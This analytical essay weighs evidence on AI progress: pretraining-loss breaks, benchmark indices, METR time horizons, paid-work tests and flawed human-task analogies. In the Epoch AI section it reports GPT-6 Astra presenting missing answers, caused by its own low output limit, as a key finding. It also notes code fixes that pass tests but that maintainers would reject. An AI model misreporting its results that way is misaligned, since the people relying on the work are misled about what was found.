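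In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Using perplexity instead would lower this ratio only to about 6.5, because the total change in loss is small. The choice between loss and perplexity therefore can't explain the break.

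The measurements themselves are less secure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small and that Toby Ord worries the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new way of dividing text into tokens that came with GPT-4o. If the new method cuts the same text into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well has a loss per token about 5% higher. Without a correction, the change would hide some of the early progress and make the later progress look faster by comparison.

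Even a real break in the trend may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that followed, in about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, much of the steep slope reflects a one-time release of delayed progress, and extrapolating it into 2027 would be a mistake.

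The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how much a given fall in loss improves a model's abilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Loss also does not measure anything that models learn after pretraining. Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

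*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ho and colleagues also place the two models far apart, at 1.77 and 2.51, a difference equivalent to about 16 months of frontier progress.

### Three breaks at three dates

| Finding | Date of the break | Speed-up | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
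| Ho and colleagues, frontier models | April 2024 | 1.95 times | Index built from public benchmarks |
| METR, Anthropic's models | October 2025 | 1.9 times | Anthropic's version of that index |
| Cotra and colleagues, OpenAI's models | February 2026 | 7.1 times | Pretraining loss |

These three breaks are different events, so they don't amount to three confirmations that AI progress is accelerating. Loss is the most independent of the three measures, and it doesn't confirm either of the other breaks. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years that includes all of the 2024 speed-up on the ECI. The benchmark indices show no break in early 2026, when the loss began to fall quickly.

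METR proposed an explanation for the second mismatch on 5 December 2026. According to Techkoll, METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Loss measures single predictions, so it would not reflect this ability, but benchmark scores depend heavily on it. METR presents the idea in a research note that has had less review than its usual reports.

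There is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026 than before, and fairly good evidence that benchmark progress sped up in 2024. The evidence for a general acceleration since late 2025 is weaker and comes mostly from one company's internal index. The three speed-ups cannot be added together because no common scale exists for them.

### Checking extrapolations against results

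A scale deserves more trust if trends on it predict later results. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood in September 2024 and compared it with later results. The forecast was slightly too low, but they had deliberately chosen the hardest date to forecast from, just as reasoning models appeared.

How bad such a miss looks depends on the scale. The rates before and after their break differ by 0.34 units a year. A forecast that kept to the old rate for a year after the break would have been behind by about six months of progress at the new rate. The same forecast, converted to a time horizon, would have been too short by a factor of 3.5.

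In late 2025, Ho and colleagues forecast a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. Counting back from there at 0.55 units a year gives an ECI of about 167 for November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. The forecast was too low by about half a year of progress, or a factor of almost three in time horizon. Both errors are modest for a straight-line forecast that ignores the causes of progress, and they are in the same direction.

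Informed people have also underestimated the pace of progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, describes AI research speeding itself up until it produces superhuman systems. Mowshowitz considers the twofold research speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of that scenario. Naam compares the scenario with the companies' figures for their own work and finds that its time horizons at an 80% success rate are 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. The scenario underestimated the pace of research at one company and, on Naam's figures, greatly overestimated the length of the real tasks that AI can reliably finish.

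## What test scores show about paid work and judgement

By Naam's figures, AI can complete much longer tasks on benchmarks than companies can rely on it to finish in their own work. AI may be improving at ordinary work along the same path as on benchmarks, only later. Or benchmarks may consist mostly of tasks on which AI improves for special reasons, which would make progress on them a poor guide to most jobs. Tests that use paid work or call for judgement provide some evidence about which explanation is right.

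### Why benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) describes the usual benchmark task as well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Much paid work is none of these. Tasks depend on one another, goals shift during a project, and sometimes the hard part is working out what needs doing. Colleagues may disagree afterwards about how well the work went. METR accepts that its own tasks are "cleaner" than paid work. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when they are based on the whole result instead of an automatic check.

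Cost explains much of the preference for clean tasks. METR runs a model six times on each task, around a thousand runs in all, and paying experts to mark each new model's runs would be very expensive. Human comparisons are expensive too. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour.

Tasks that are quick to mark are also the easiest to train on, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. If a round of training needs 100,000 scored attempts, a program that checks one per second finishes in about 28 hours. An expert who spends half an hour on each needs 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Some work can't be scored until much later. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and takes a long time to confirm.

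A high score on a checkable task may therefore reflect either broad ability or how well the task suits this kind of training. Hong and colleagues compare a model in the second case to a high school student whose teachers prepare them for the SAT.

### Tests closer to paid work

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's test of its own work all use tasks from real jobs, but they mark them differently.

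| Test | Source of the tasks | Judges | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | Other professionals, who don't know which work is the AI's | A professional's version of the same work | Best model equal or better in 47.6% of cases (autumn 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 paid freelance projects in 23 fields | Human evaluators | A professional's finished project | 2.5% acceptable (October 2025), 41.3% (November 2026) |
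| Epoch AI's work tasks | The organisation's regular work | Epoch AI | The standard it sets for employees | 65% of requirements met (October 2026), no model up to standard (November 2026) |

When OpenAI published GDPval in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was the leading model. By December, OpenAI reported that its own GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. These results come close to a direct comparison with people, but each task is a single brief with the necessary files attached. The test leaves out finding the relevant information and revising a draft after the client has seen it.

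The company Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval called GDPval-AA, which ranks models by comparing their work with one another's. The ranking can show which model's work a judge prefers, but not whether either model's work would satisfy an employer. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 still led the newer Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA in November 2026.

GDPval's choice of occupations is also open to dispute. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing fields by their share of the economy is a mistake, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in eleven fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and finance, and deliberately omits government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on it despite doing badly at software engineering.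 Their selection suits tracking the most valuable uses of AI, but it would be an odd sample for estimating how much of people's work AI can do.

The Remote Labor Index figure from the same autumn was much lower than GDPval's, at 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6% of the failures involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. A freelance client wants the whole commission in usable form, so a good design with a missing file still counts as a failure.

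Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or 99 of the 240 projects. In Anthropic's results, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%, or 50 projects. With 240 projects, two equally good models would rarely differ by more than about 8 points by chance, so the gain is real. Mowshowitz takes it as proof that Fable 5.2 can handle tasks that were previously impossible for AI.

It is less obvious why Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA and on the Elo version of AA-Briefcase. Mowshowitz points out that both depend on a judge's view of the finished work, but so does the Remote Labor Index. The difference may be in what the judges have to decide. A model can win many head-to-head comparisons with clearer or better-presented work on jobs both models can do, but it gains on the Remote Labor Index only by producing acceptable work on projects where it used to fail.

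### When 65% is a failure

Epoch AI marks models against the same requirements it would apply to an employee's work. In the October round, Hong and colleagues found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

Some of the failures came from poor judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one. The models did better at coding and data analysis.

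Hong and colleagues warn against reading a score of 65% as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Also, if a task has ten requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each, its chance of meeting all ten is lower than its chance of meeting any single one.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
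| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real mistakes tend to cluster in the same pieces of work, so the effect will usually be weaker than this. Even so, a steadily improving model's score on an all-or-nothing test could stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. Part of the delay between progress on ordinary benchmarks and progress on paid work may therefore come from the marking rule.

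Hong found that all six models fell short in the November round, but that result shows little about how fast they are improving. In February, the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and AI failed all of his tasks. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI partly automated that step and removed it from the test. Removing it makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but it hides progress. If a model scores 100% on one task and 60% on each of five others, its average is 67%, and dropping the first task lowers the average to 60%.

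### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a direct comparison between automatic marking and a professional's decision. SWE-bench Verified counts a bug fix as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. The people who maintain a software project also consider whether the change is readable and whether it will cause trouble elsewhere. In a March 2026 note, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to, METR concluded that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing fixes from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

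If a model's fixes pass the tests for 80% of the bugs and maintainers accept half of those fixes, the model produces acceptable code for 40% of the bugs. That is much lower than the test score, but it counts only first drafts. A human contributor would normally get comments from the maintainers and try again, which the models could not do.

The figure would be more informative if it were measured for each new generation of models. If maintainers kept accepting half of the passing fixes, the number of acceptable fixes would grow in proportion to the benchmark score. A falling share would mean that models were improving faster at passing tests than at writing code that maintainers accept.

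### How much faster people work with AI

AI can be useful at work without finishing a job alone, so METR has also measured how it affects the speed of people's work. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's earlier finding that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% between February and June 2025. Models available that spring already did well on coding benchmarks.

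METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, but Becker and colleagues consider its data unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and AI probably helped those developers most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task took. METR still thinks newer models speed developers up materially. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR sees reasons to doubt that the effect is so large.

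METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot from November 2026 that gave every participant an AI model, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI. The pilot randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training) a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

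That figure compares one model with another, so it can't be compared with the earlier 20% slowdown, which measured work with AI against work without it. It may also reflect a modest difference in the final result. When people optimise a program, the largest gains often come early, and the last few hours may add little. A slightly better model could then reach the other model's final result much sooner.

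The task also had an outcome that could be measured in time, so METR's experiment is better evidence about the speed of well-defined research work than about the choice of what to research. The participants could supply any judgement that the models lacked.

### Testing judgement directly

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues included a task that asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. Designing an evaluation requires deciding which ability is worth measuring and finding tasks that reveal it, and no program can check whether that choice was good.

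Press accounts differ on how useful the results were. Newsroom America, drawing on *MIT Technology Review*, reported that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If that is right, the models had not reached the researchers' standard, but the result has a floor effect, because a design that needed one more day's work would count the same as a hopeless one. It therefore doesn't show whether the latest models came closer than their predecessors.

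In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which METR (2026) had used in September to test Opus 5.5. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, explains that it contains more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and models both rate each argument, and the benchmark compares their ratings. Todd finds that models have improved rapidly over the past three years and estimates that they will match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. On that estimate, they are about one to one and a half years behind.

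LMCA tests whether a model can recognise a good argument, which is only part of judgement. Producing a good argument is harder to test and often harder to do. The experts' ratings also work as an answer key, so a developer could train a model to predict them. The evaluation-design task has no such key, and the reported result on it was much worse.

METR noticed a similar weakness when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no previously tested public model had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. In November, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 and called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". The evidence came mainly from a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model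 quickly, and from information Anthropic supplied. Because METR's claim is limited to verifiable tasks, it doesn't show how much the model's judgement had improved.

### A delay or a separate path

If paid work follows the general trend with a delay, scores on the Remote Labor Index should rise with the ECI along a logistic curve, just as other benchmark scores do. GPT-5, at 150 on the ECI, completed 1.7% of the projects, according to the same reader's comment. GPT-6 Astra, at 169, completed 20.8%. The curve through these two points has a slope of 0.14 and a difficulty of 178. For Fable 5.2, at 174, it predicts

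$$\sigma(0.14 \times [174 - 178]) \approx 36\%$$

and the actual score was 41.3%. GPT-5's result represents only four projects, and allowing for luck in that number gives predictions from about 30% to 43%. Fable 5.2's large gain is therefore roughly what the index would lead one to expect. There is no sign here that paid work has fallen away from the general trend, and Zhu's failure to find a separate economic factor points in the same direction.

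This is a weak test, though, because a curve with two adjustable numbers will pass near most sets of three rising points. The stronger scaffolding that the Center for AI Safety gave newer models may also explain part of the rise since 2025.

Todd argues on broader grounds that AI is a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. He says that verifiability is a matter of degree, that the usual training methods still work when feedback is slower or less exact, and that models carry over some of what they learn from checkable tasks. He cites Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal work. GPT-5.4 could not complete any of its tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November, although the two figures seem to come from different versions of the test. He also cites steady gains in creative writing when people compare models' texts side by side. He concedes that research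 taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but thinks they are probably still improving fast.

Some of this evidence is limited because the tests measure judgement by making it checkable. Todd's example for research taste asks a model to design experiments that improve some outcome, such as a model's performance on a particular task. A model with better taste achieves the same performance with less computing power. This measure is ingenious, but it produces a score that a developer could use as a training reward. We would therefore expect scores on such tests to rise even if AI improved only where somebody had built a scoring rule and stayed weak elsewhere.

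The same doubt applies to the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5.2 may do better because general ability carries over to freelance work, or because Anthropic trained it on many similar commissions graded by experts. The difference matters because, in the second case, each new kind of work would need its own examples and expert graders, and progress would be slow wherever these were scarce.

The evidence favours the view that AI's shortfall is temporary for work that a client can inspect when it is finished. Scores awarded by human judges have risen quickly from near zero. The case is much weaker for deciding what is worth doing. METR and Epoch AI have both found that models fall short at this, and neither has yet published a long enough series of results to show a trend.

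Testing GPT-6.2 Astra on the Remote Labor Index would be easy and useful, because it is roughly level with Fable 5.2 on the ECI. If it completed between 35% and 41% of the projects under the same conditions, that would fit a common trend. A score near its predecessor's 21% would suggest that Fable 5.2's jump came more from something particular in Anthropic's training.

Even a high score would not show that skill at checkable tasks carries over, since OpenAI could also have trained its model on similar commissions. A developer could test this by giving one of two identical copies of a model further reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone. Experts would then mark both copies' research plans and evaluation designs without knowing which copy produced them, on a scale fine enough to show improvement even in work that is not yet "useful". If the copy with the extra training did clearly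 better, its gains would have carried over to judgement. If it improved greatly at mathematics and code but its plans stayed as poor as before, rising benchmark scores would be no reason to expect better judgement later.

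## How comparisons with human tasks go wrong

With people, nobody waits for an experiment to find out whether one skill carries over to another. An employer who hires a chemist with a doctorate assumes that she can also follow a safety briefing, book a train and notice that a chart is upside down. Capability analogies apply the same reasoning to AI:

1. People who can do X can usually do Y.
2. This model can do X.
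3. So this model can probably do Y.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first line is about people and the second is about a model. The argument needs a further premise, that models that can do X can also do Y, as people can. A general factor doesn't establish that premise, since models can rank in the same order on X and Y and still all be worse than people at Y.

Much of what the employer assumes has little to do with the doctorate. Suppose 96% of chemists can solve a simple visual puzzle, and so can 95% of all adults. Learning that someone is a chemist then barely changes the estimated chance that she can solve it, which rests almost entirely on her being an adult. That estimate doesn't carry over to a model that passes a chemistry exam, so somebody has to test the model on the puzzle.

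### Hard for people, easy for AI

David Rein of METR, who worked on the science test GPQA, described the confusion over models' uneven abilities in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025. Models could answer roughly PhD-level science questions and International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but they often failed at tasks only slightly harder than booking a flight. He compared this with long multiplication in the 1940s, which was slow and expensive for people but easy for the machines that soon followed.

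A "PhD-level" score on GPQA means that a model can pick the right answer to science questions that clever people from other fields get wrong. The score is good evidence that the model will do well on similar questions, but weak evidence about research, which also involves choosing the question and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong. In Epoch AI's work tasks, GPT-6 Astra failed to notice when an experiment had gone wrong. The score is no better as evidence about simple visual puzzles, on which models trailed ordinary people long after overtaking specialists on science tests.

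An example from spring 2025 shows how misleading it can be to rank tasks by how hard humans find them. The figures come from *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025), and each row describes a different AI system.

| Task | Time for a person | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple jobs on a computer (OSWorld) | About 2 minutes | 42.5% |
| METR's software tasks | About 1 hour | 50% |
| Finding details in very long texts | Days, if the person has to read it all | 83.1% |

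Somebody who ranked these tasks by human time would have had the order for AI exactly backwards.

Human time is a better guide to difficulty for AI within METR's software tasks, but it leaves a lot unexplained. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis on LessWrong, estimates that one standard deviation of unexplained difficulty is equivalent to multiplying the human time by 4.7. A ten-minute task that is one standard deviation harder or easier than average for its length is therefore as hard for AI as a typical task of 47 minutes or two minutes, respectively. Some of this spread probably comes from errors in the human times, because METR estimated many of them rather than measuring them.

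### Success half the time and success almost always

A person who can usually finish a 100-minute task will very rarely fail at a half-minute one of the same kind. Duration analogies borrow this reliability without checking it. For a model, it depends on the slope $\beta$. Solving METR's success formula for the task length $t$ at which a model with time horizon $h$ succeeds with probability $p$ gives

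$$t = h \cdot 2^{-\ln(p/(1-p))\,/\,\beta}$$

Two models can both have a horizon of 100 minutes at 50% success but different horizons at 80%, if one has a slope of 0.6 and the other a slope of 1.2. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and $\ln 4$ is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by the slope gives the number of times the 100 minutes must be halved. The first model needs 2.31 halvings, which leaves 20 minutes, and the second needs 1.16, which leaves 45 minutes. At 99% success the odds are 99 to 1 and $\ln 99$ is 4.60, so the first model needs 7.66 halvings, which leaves half a minute.

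| Success rate | Horizon at slope 0.6 | Horizon at slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.3 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 50% | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 3.3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 7 minutes |

Both models "do 100-minute tasks". The one with the steeper slope is better for someone who will use its work unchecked. The other sometimes succeeds at tasks that would take a person all day, so it is better for someone who can easily recognise and discard failures.

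METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 look like a real example. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, a LessWrong post, reports that the model had the longest 50% horizon METR had published, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of 32 minutes. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a slope of about 0.4. A commenter adds that Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours and about half of those that take four to sixteen, so its success rate didn't fall steadily as tasks got longer.

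The slope of a single model's fitted curve is hard to measure, though. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports the effect of altering Claude Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Without a few odd failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could be much steeper. METR also predicted results left out of the fit more accurately when it gave all models the same slope than when it gave each its own. The difference between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max may therefore be mostly noise.

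Estimates of an 80% horizon also depend on how it is defined. In the comments on the LessWrong reanalysis, a METR employee compared three figures for what was probably the same model. METR's was 42 minutes. The reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 5 minutes for a task picked at random, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it. The random-task figure is the relevant one for someone who gives a model whatever task comes up next.

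The comparison with a person still goes wrong despite these doubts about individual slopes. Cotra reports that METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a human more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The claim that it "can do day-long software tasks" is therefore true of 74% of these tasks if "can do" means "has done", and 21% if it means "can be trusted to do". People rarely need to make this distinction when they talk about a colleague.

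### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

The half-minute figure in the table comes from extending a curve far beyond the success rates that METR's data can support. Ho made a similar calculation, which he calls a naive extrapolation, for the best model of early 2025. Its time horizon fell from an hour at 50% success to about 15 minutes at 80%, so it shrank fourfold as the odds of success rose fourfold. If that pattern held, the horizon at 99% success would be about a hundredth of an hour, or less than a minute.

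METR does not report 99% horizons. Thomas Kwa, in his January 2026 note for METR, estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, but METR's original paper used only about 170 tasks in all. A small sample can't distinguish a very reliable model from a fairly reliable one. A model with a true success rate of 97% has a 40% chance of passing 30 tasks out of 30. On 300 tasks it would fail about nine, compared with three for a model at 99%. The tasks also have to be varied, or they may leave out the kind of problem that the model fails in actual use.

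Faulty tasks also make a 99% time horizon hard to measure. If 2% of the tasks are broken, no model can score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people doing them.

METR expects time horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because those at 50% and 80% have. But Kwa points out that both come from the same curve, which has only two parameters, so they are not fully independent and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. He also notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, so the trend at higher reliability matters in practice.

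### A year of progress in two fields

A stage of education is a useful summary of a person's progress because a student's abilities develop together. A school pupil who becomes a graduate has usually also become better at driving, negotiating and managing money, since those skills had the same years to develop. Describing AI as "a school pupil last year, a graduate this year" therefore encourages listeners to expect similar progress in every field.

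Suppose the horizon doubles every four months in software and every 20 months in another field, roughly the rate METR estimated for Tesla's self-driving system.

| | Last year | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 16 hours |
| Other field | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 4.6 minutes |

The other field takes five years to make the eightfold gain that software makes in one. The second row can't be worked out from the first, so the story about pupils and graduates has no predictive value for the other field until someone measures that field's doubling time.

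In a 2025 comment on Ho's article, Kwa said that both horizons and their growth rates varied significantly between domains. Another commenter expected performance to improve more slowly on tests that track economic output more closely. Kwa predicted that such tests would be harder by a constant factor but that performance on them would improve at similar rates. If Naam's conversion between the two scales is sound, his figures for OpenAI's internal work support the other commenter, because horizons on that work grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

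Forecasts based on growth trends are also unreliable over long periods within one field. The LessWrong reanalysis fitted four curves to METR's recent data, including one that speeds up and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa gives an example from the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Changing one assumption about how much easier or harder each doubling becomes moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

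### Newcomers, colleagues and clocks

A comparison can also mislead on the task that was measured, if the listener imagines a person working under different conditions. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the project. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's article in the online publication Transformer, reports that when METR gave issues from its own software to such newcomers and to the software's maintainers, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. A task that takes a newcomer five hours would then take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. An employer who hears that AI "does five-hour tasks" and thinks of the firm's own engineers will overestimate the saving.

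Human completion times can also overstate how much work a short task involves. Witkin quotes METR's review of 50 recordings, which found that people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on 5- to 15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task may therefore contain as little as two and a half minutes of the work it is meant to represent.

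An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about eight hours, and doesn't mean that a model works unattended for that long. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go. Rein said in 2025 that METR's limit on how much text a model could process kept the cost of its long tasks to a tenth or less of the cost of hiring a qualified person.

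People still have to deal with an AI's failures, and a longer time horizon doesn't reduce that work in proportion. Kwa notes that an AI needing half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways. If ten six-minute corrections become five twelve-minute ones, the supervisor still spends an hour correcting errors.

For very long tasks, the comparison isn't well defined. Someone on a three-year project gets comments from a manager, negotiates with colleagues and changes plans. No task in METR's suite involves the model conversing with a person, so a "three-year horizon" could mean doing the project with normal supervision or entirely alone.

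### Why hour-long horizons did not automate email

Ho brought several of these problems together in May 2025. METR had found that the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take people roughly an hour. But people were still writing their own emails, most of which take less than an hour. If a time horizon covered everything a person can do in that time, a "ten-minute AGI", an AI able to do any ten-minute job, would already have existed.

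He gives three reasons why it didn't. The horizon was measured on software tasks, and by some estimates even all remote work makes up only about 35% of tasks in the American economy. The success rate was 50%, but many jobs need 95% or more. And METR's tasks came with all the information needed to do them, which ordinary work rarely does.

Ho's inbox illustrates the last of these. It included an email about a possible job, a follow-up to an earlier conversation, a request for feedback and a request for career advice. A model could write a fluent reply to any of them in seconds, but it wouldn't know what Ho and the sender had said over lunch, what Ho thought of the work or which opportunities interested him. Giving it that context might mean routinely recording conversations, which would raise privacy and security problems.

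The argument is persuasive against reading a horizon as a share of jobs, but less so as evidence about ability, because people may not automate something that a model could do. Ho acknowledges this and cites a survey in which 27% of respondents never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said the tools were not helpful, required or used in their jobs. That is only their opinion, and it mixes a judgement about the tools with a statement about the workplace. Missing context isn't a fixed limit on a model either, since the same model could write better replies if it had access to a mailbox and calendar.

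Ho also calls it absurd to conclude that an AI that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy. He reasons that although any long job consists of short steps, splitting it up creates new work. Each step depends on what happened in the others, and when the result is bad, somebody has to find out which step caused it.

Ho takes METR's results as good evidence of exponential improvement on software benchmarks and puts more weight on the doubling time than on the level.

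### Whether METR's human times can be trusted

Witkin goes much further and argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from METR's chart. METR recruited most of the people it timed through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour. For the largest group of tasks, it had about three successful attempts per task. Many tasks had solutions on the public internet. On the messier half of the tasks, which more closely resemble real work, none of the models in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time.

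The net effect of the pay scheme on the recorded times is unclear, which weakens the complaint about pay. Hourly pay rewards working slowly, and only the fastest person on each task got a bonus for speed. But Rein and Ho both describe an incentive to give up early on a hard task and move on to one with a better chance of a bonus.

METR has since checked one part of the complaint about public solutions by leaving out the 15% of tasks that it had published. This changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than about 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came mainly from a few AI research tasks, which Anthropic said it had not trained on. The check doesn't fully answer Witkin, because solutions to unpublished tasks can still be online.

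Defenders of the chart often say that errors in the human times would change the levels but not the trend. Witkin replies that the errors may grow with task length, since a specialist can't save much time on a one-minute task but might save most of a day on a long one. If so, the long tasks are shorter than the chart shows, and progress has been slower.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose METR's human times are right for the shortest tasks but ten times too long for the longest, with the error growing smoothly in between. The measured times span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings, so the true times would span a factor of 1,000, or 10 doublings. Models would then have covered three quarters as many doublings as the chart shows, and a doubling time of seven months would become a little over nine. That is a serious correction, but growth would still be exponential.

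Witkin also expected that accurate error bars for the human times would be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times, the confidence intervals for model horizons widened by only 14%. This calculation can't detect a bias shared by everyone METR recruited, so it doesn't answer Witkin's objection to the sample.

His critique therefore undermines the levels, and especially sentences about what "humans" can do in an hour, but it doesn't show that the chart contains no information. METR could settle the matter by paying specialists to repeat its long tasks and checking whether the times shrink by more than they do on short ones.

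### What a careful comparison can predict

METR had good reasons to choose human time despite these problems. Most people know what an afternoon's work is. Rein explains that METR wanted a measure that connected directly to real work and set aside how much expertise a task needs (which is mainly what "PhD-level" describes), since other tests already cover expertise and AI acquires it easily. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation both take a couple of minutes for people who know how, although the equation seems harder. Rein considers this close to what the measure is meant to do, because he wants to measure how long a chain of actions a model can complete.

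Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for any scale of this kind. The tasks should represent real ones, a single number should describe each model and each task well enough, and the human measurement should be accurate and have a clear meaning. That measurement should also predict how difficult tasks are for AI, and equal steps should mean the same thing along the whole scale. Nguyen and Fithian assume the first three conditions and test the last two. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, but equal steps do not always mean the same thing.

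Comparisons that stay within such a domain can support forecasts. In September 2025, when GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, Rein calculated that a four-month doubling time would imply a horizon of four hours by the end of the year, eight by the following spring and sixteen by the autumn of 2026. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 that winter and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February. By May, the best models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure. The projection was close at first and then too low, but it was far more informative than no forecast.

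The same method gives absurd results in other domains. Ho describes a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that used chess as the test and found horizons of hours or days for the early 1990s, when no program could do an hour of ordinary office work. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but the mismatch would remain even if the conversion were far off.

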